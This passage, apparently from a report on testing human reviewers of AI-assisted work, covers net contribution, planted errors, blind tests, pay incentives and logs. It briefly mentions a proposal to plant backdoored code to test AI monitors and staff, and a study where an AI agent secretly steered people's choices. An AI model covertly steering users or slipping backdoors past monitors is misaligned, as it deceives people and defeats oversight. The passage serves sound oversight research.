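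A positive net contribution is good evidence that a reviewer understands the work and directs it, because improving accuracy requires recognising errors and correcting them. A result of zero is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may not see the errors, or may see them but lack the power to act. The measure also leaves out origination, since the benefit of an excellent prompt is already included in the accuracy of the AI alone.

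*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, the person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either could alone. A positive net contribution shows only that the two together beat the AI alone, so a claim of synergy also requires measuring how the person does unaided.

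Estimating net contribution takes a lot of data. With only 60 overrides, chance alone could move the result by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. It also requires knowing which decisions were right, including a sample of those the reviewer accepted. For some decisions, nobody ever finds out. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that supervisors may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, partly because of gaps in what they verify.

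### Planting errors

An employer can avoid some of these problems by using **seeded errors**, which are mistakes that a tester plants in normal work, already knowing the right answers. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose contents the regulator knows but the laboratories don't.

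*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at a European airport caught 88 percent of the projected threats. Earlier studies had reported rates of about 80 to 90 percent. Under EU rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to take more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

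Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research say that AI companies have tested their AI monitors with planted failures, but that nobody has published a comparable test of their human reviewers. They propose planting flaws in AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the staff. They would also plant bad proposals among the decisions a company reserves for humans, and count how many the humans reject.

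A seeded test can put an upper limit on a reviewer's miss rate. Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 planted errors. If their true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, so the employer can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate limit. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent would therefore take about 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit to about 7.7 percent.

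This applies only to errors like the planted ones, in similar working conditions. Cora might catch 60 faulty bolt holes and then miss a cracked rib. A perfect score also doesn't rule out harm from false alarms. In the earlier example, a reviewer who corrects all 80 errors but makes 5 percent of the right answers wrong gains 80 correct decisions and loses 96.

Planted errors also have to be rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. If half of the test files contain errors, reviewers will catch a much larger share of them than they do in normal work. At one planted error per 100 files, Dev would need 15 days of approving 400 parts a day to complete 60 trials. Planting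 also makes errors more common, so his miss rate might rise once it stopped.

Planting errors seems more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concluded that screening with inserted test cases did not detect more cancers than screening by two people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies tried in earlier experiments, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

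The theoretical case is better for using planted errors to set reviewers' pay. Suppose a reviewer gets a fixed payment for each correct final answer. Careful checking changes the answer only when the AI is wrong, so if the AI's error rate falls from 4 to 1 percent, the payment has to be four times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

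Their solution is to pay a bonus for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. The employer can then control the reward for checking by setting the bonus and the share of planted errors. The model assumes that reviewers are rational and know how often errors occur, and they tested it in simulations without human reviewers. It still explains why an honest employer who pays for accuracy might end up with careless reviewers.

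### Reviewers who know they are being tested

People often work more carefully when they suspect they are being tested. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some laboratories reportedly stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives. A good score then shows what the laboratory can do at its best, which may be much better than its routine work.

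Even hidden tests can be recognisable. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images and found that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Even if the screeners caught all of these images, they must still have caught about 82 percent of the others, so recognisable images can't explain most of the high score.

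In undercover tests in the United States, by contrast, screeners failed to stop inspectors from smuggling weapons or explosives through security 95 percent of the time, according to an ABC News report cited by Good Morning America. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the inspectors were testing a whole checkpoint and the tests took place in different countries. But the difference is a good reason not to treat a high score on planted images as a measure of airport security.

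Undercover tests also have problems. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the Transportation Security Administration had judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes to be unreliable. Some airports had also failed to report how well their screeners identified prohibited items.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has put more effort into making its tests realistic. It studied how real evidence reaches each section and then submitted test cases that looked the same (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). For AI-assisted work, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes by the AI that people have since corrected. A reviewer could hardly identify these as tests without checking the output, which is what the employer wants them to do.

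### Explaining, judging first and keeping logs

**Explaining the work back** is the most direct test of understanding. An examiner could ask Ben what would happen if the steel were two millimetres thinner, or which rib would fail first under a heavier pump, and compare his answers with a simulation. Answers about a changed design are harder to rehearse than a description of the existing one.

The test is hard to standardise. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that regulators have no agreed way to measure whether an overseer understands a system's limitations. A good answer also doesn't prove that Ben used his knowledge when he approved the bracket, since he may have learned it only the night before the examination.

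The Dutch regulator suggested having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's as a safeguard, but this practice can also serve as a measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how often reviewers do this and how often they disagree with the machine. The recorded answers also show how accurate people are without the AI, which is needed to test for synergy, and whether they changed their minds for better or worse.

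Pistillo and colleagues cite a study in which people chose, 86 percent of the time, the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. A record of their first preferences would show how many of them would have chosen that option anyway, which the 86 percent figure alone doesn't show.

Judging first takes extra time, so an employer might require it only for a sample of cases. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate their initial view if they know a system will combine it with the AI's. The method works better for a loan decision than for a bracket, because Ben can't easily draw a complete design before reviewing one. He could write down the loads and the likely failure points instead.

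**Logs** are the best of these measures for origination, since they can show that the collar first appeared in Cora's message. They are weaker evidence of direction. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* points out that even when a system records every human input, the effect of each one on the output may remain unknown. An investigator could rerun the system several times without Cora's message and see how often it still produced a collar. This would help show whether she changed the result, although the idea would still be hers even if the system could have found it too.

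Logs are also hard to keep when people and AI edit the same text. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies may need systems that track which parts came from AI. It also proposes recording whether a human reviewed each output, how severe any defects were and when somebody found them. If reviewers keep approving work whose defects turn up only after release, that is much better evidence of a problem than a short review time.

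### What testing costs and what it can miss

This testing takes money and expertise. Langer and colleagues note that an organisation may have to repeat its tests when the AI or the staff change, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing people when its results are unclear. That is sensible for low-risk work, but a hospital or an aircraft manufacturer should test people even when the checklist results are clear. The tester also has to remove every planted error that the reviewer misses, because otherwise a deliberately weakened bracket could be installed on a wall.

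Rare, severe errors are especially hard to measure. If an AI system makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 2,000 decisions has an 82 percent chance of containing none. The reviewer's net contribution in such a sample could be zero or slightly negative, even if the reviewer would have caught the fatal mistake. The employer can give severe errors more weight and plant some deliberately, but only if somebody has thought of them. For example, testers at Uber who had not considered pedestrians away from crosswalks would not have planted errors involving them.

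Some work has no agreed right answer, so nobody can calculate its accuracy. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't always satisfy at once. Much ordinary work is similar, such as choosing a company's strategy or deciding how to end an essay. An employer can still plant errors that everyone would recognise, such as an invented source or a missing page. To examine the person's judgment, the employer can ask them to record a preference before seeing the AI's, explain their final choice and say what would have changed their mind. Their answers can show that they understood and directed the work, even when experts disagree about whether the choice was good.
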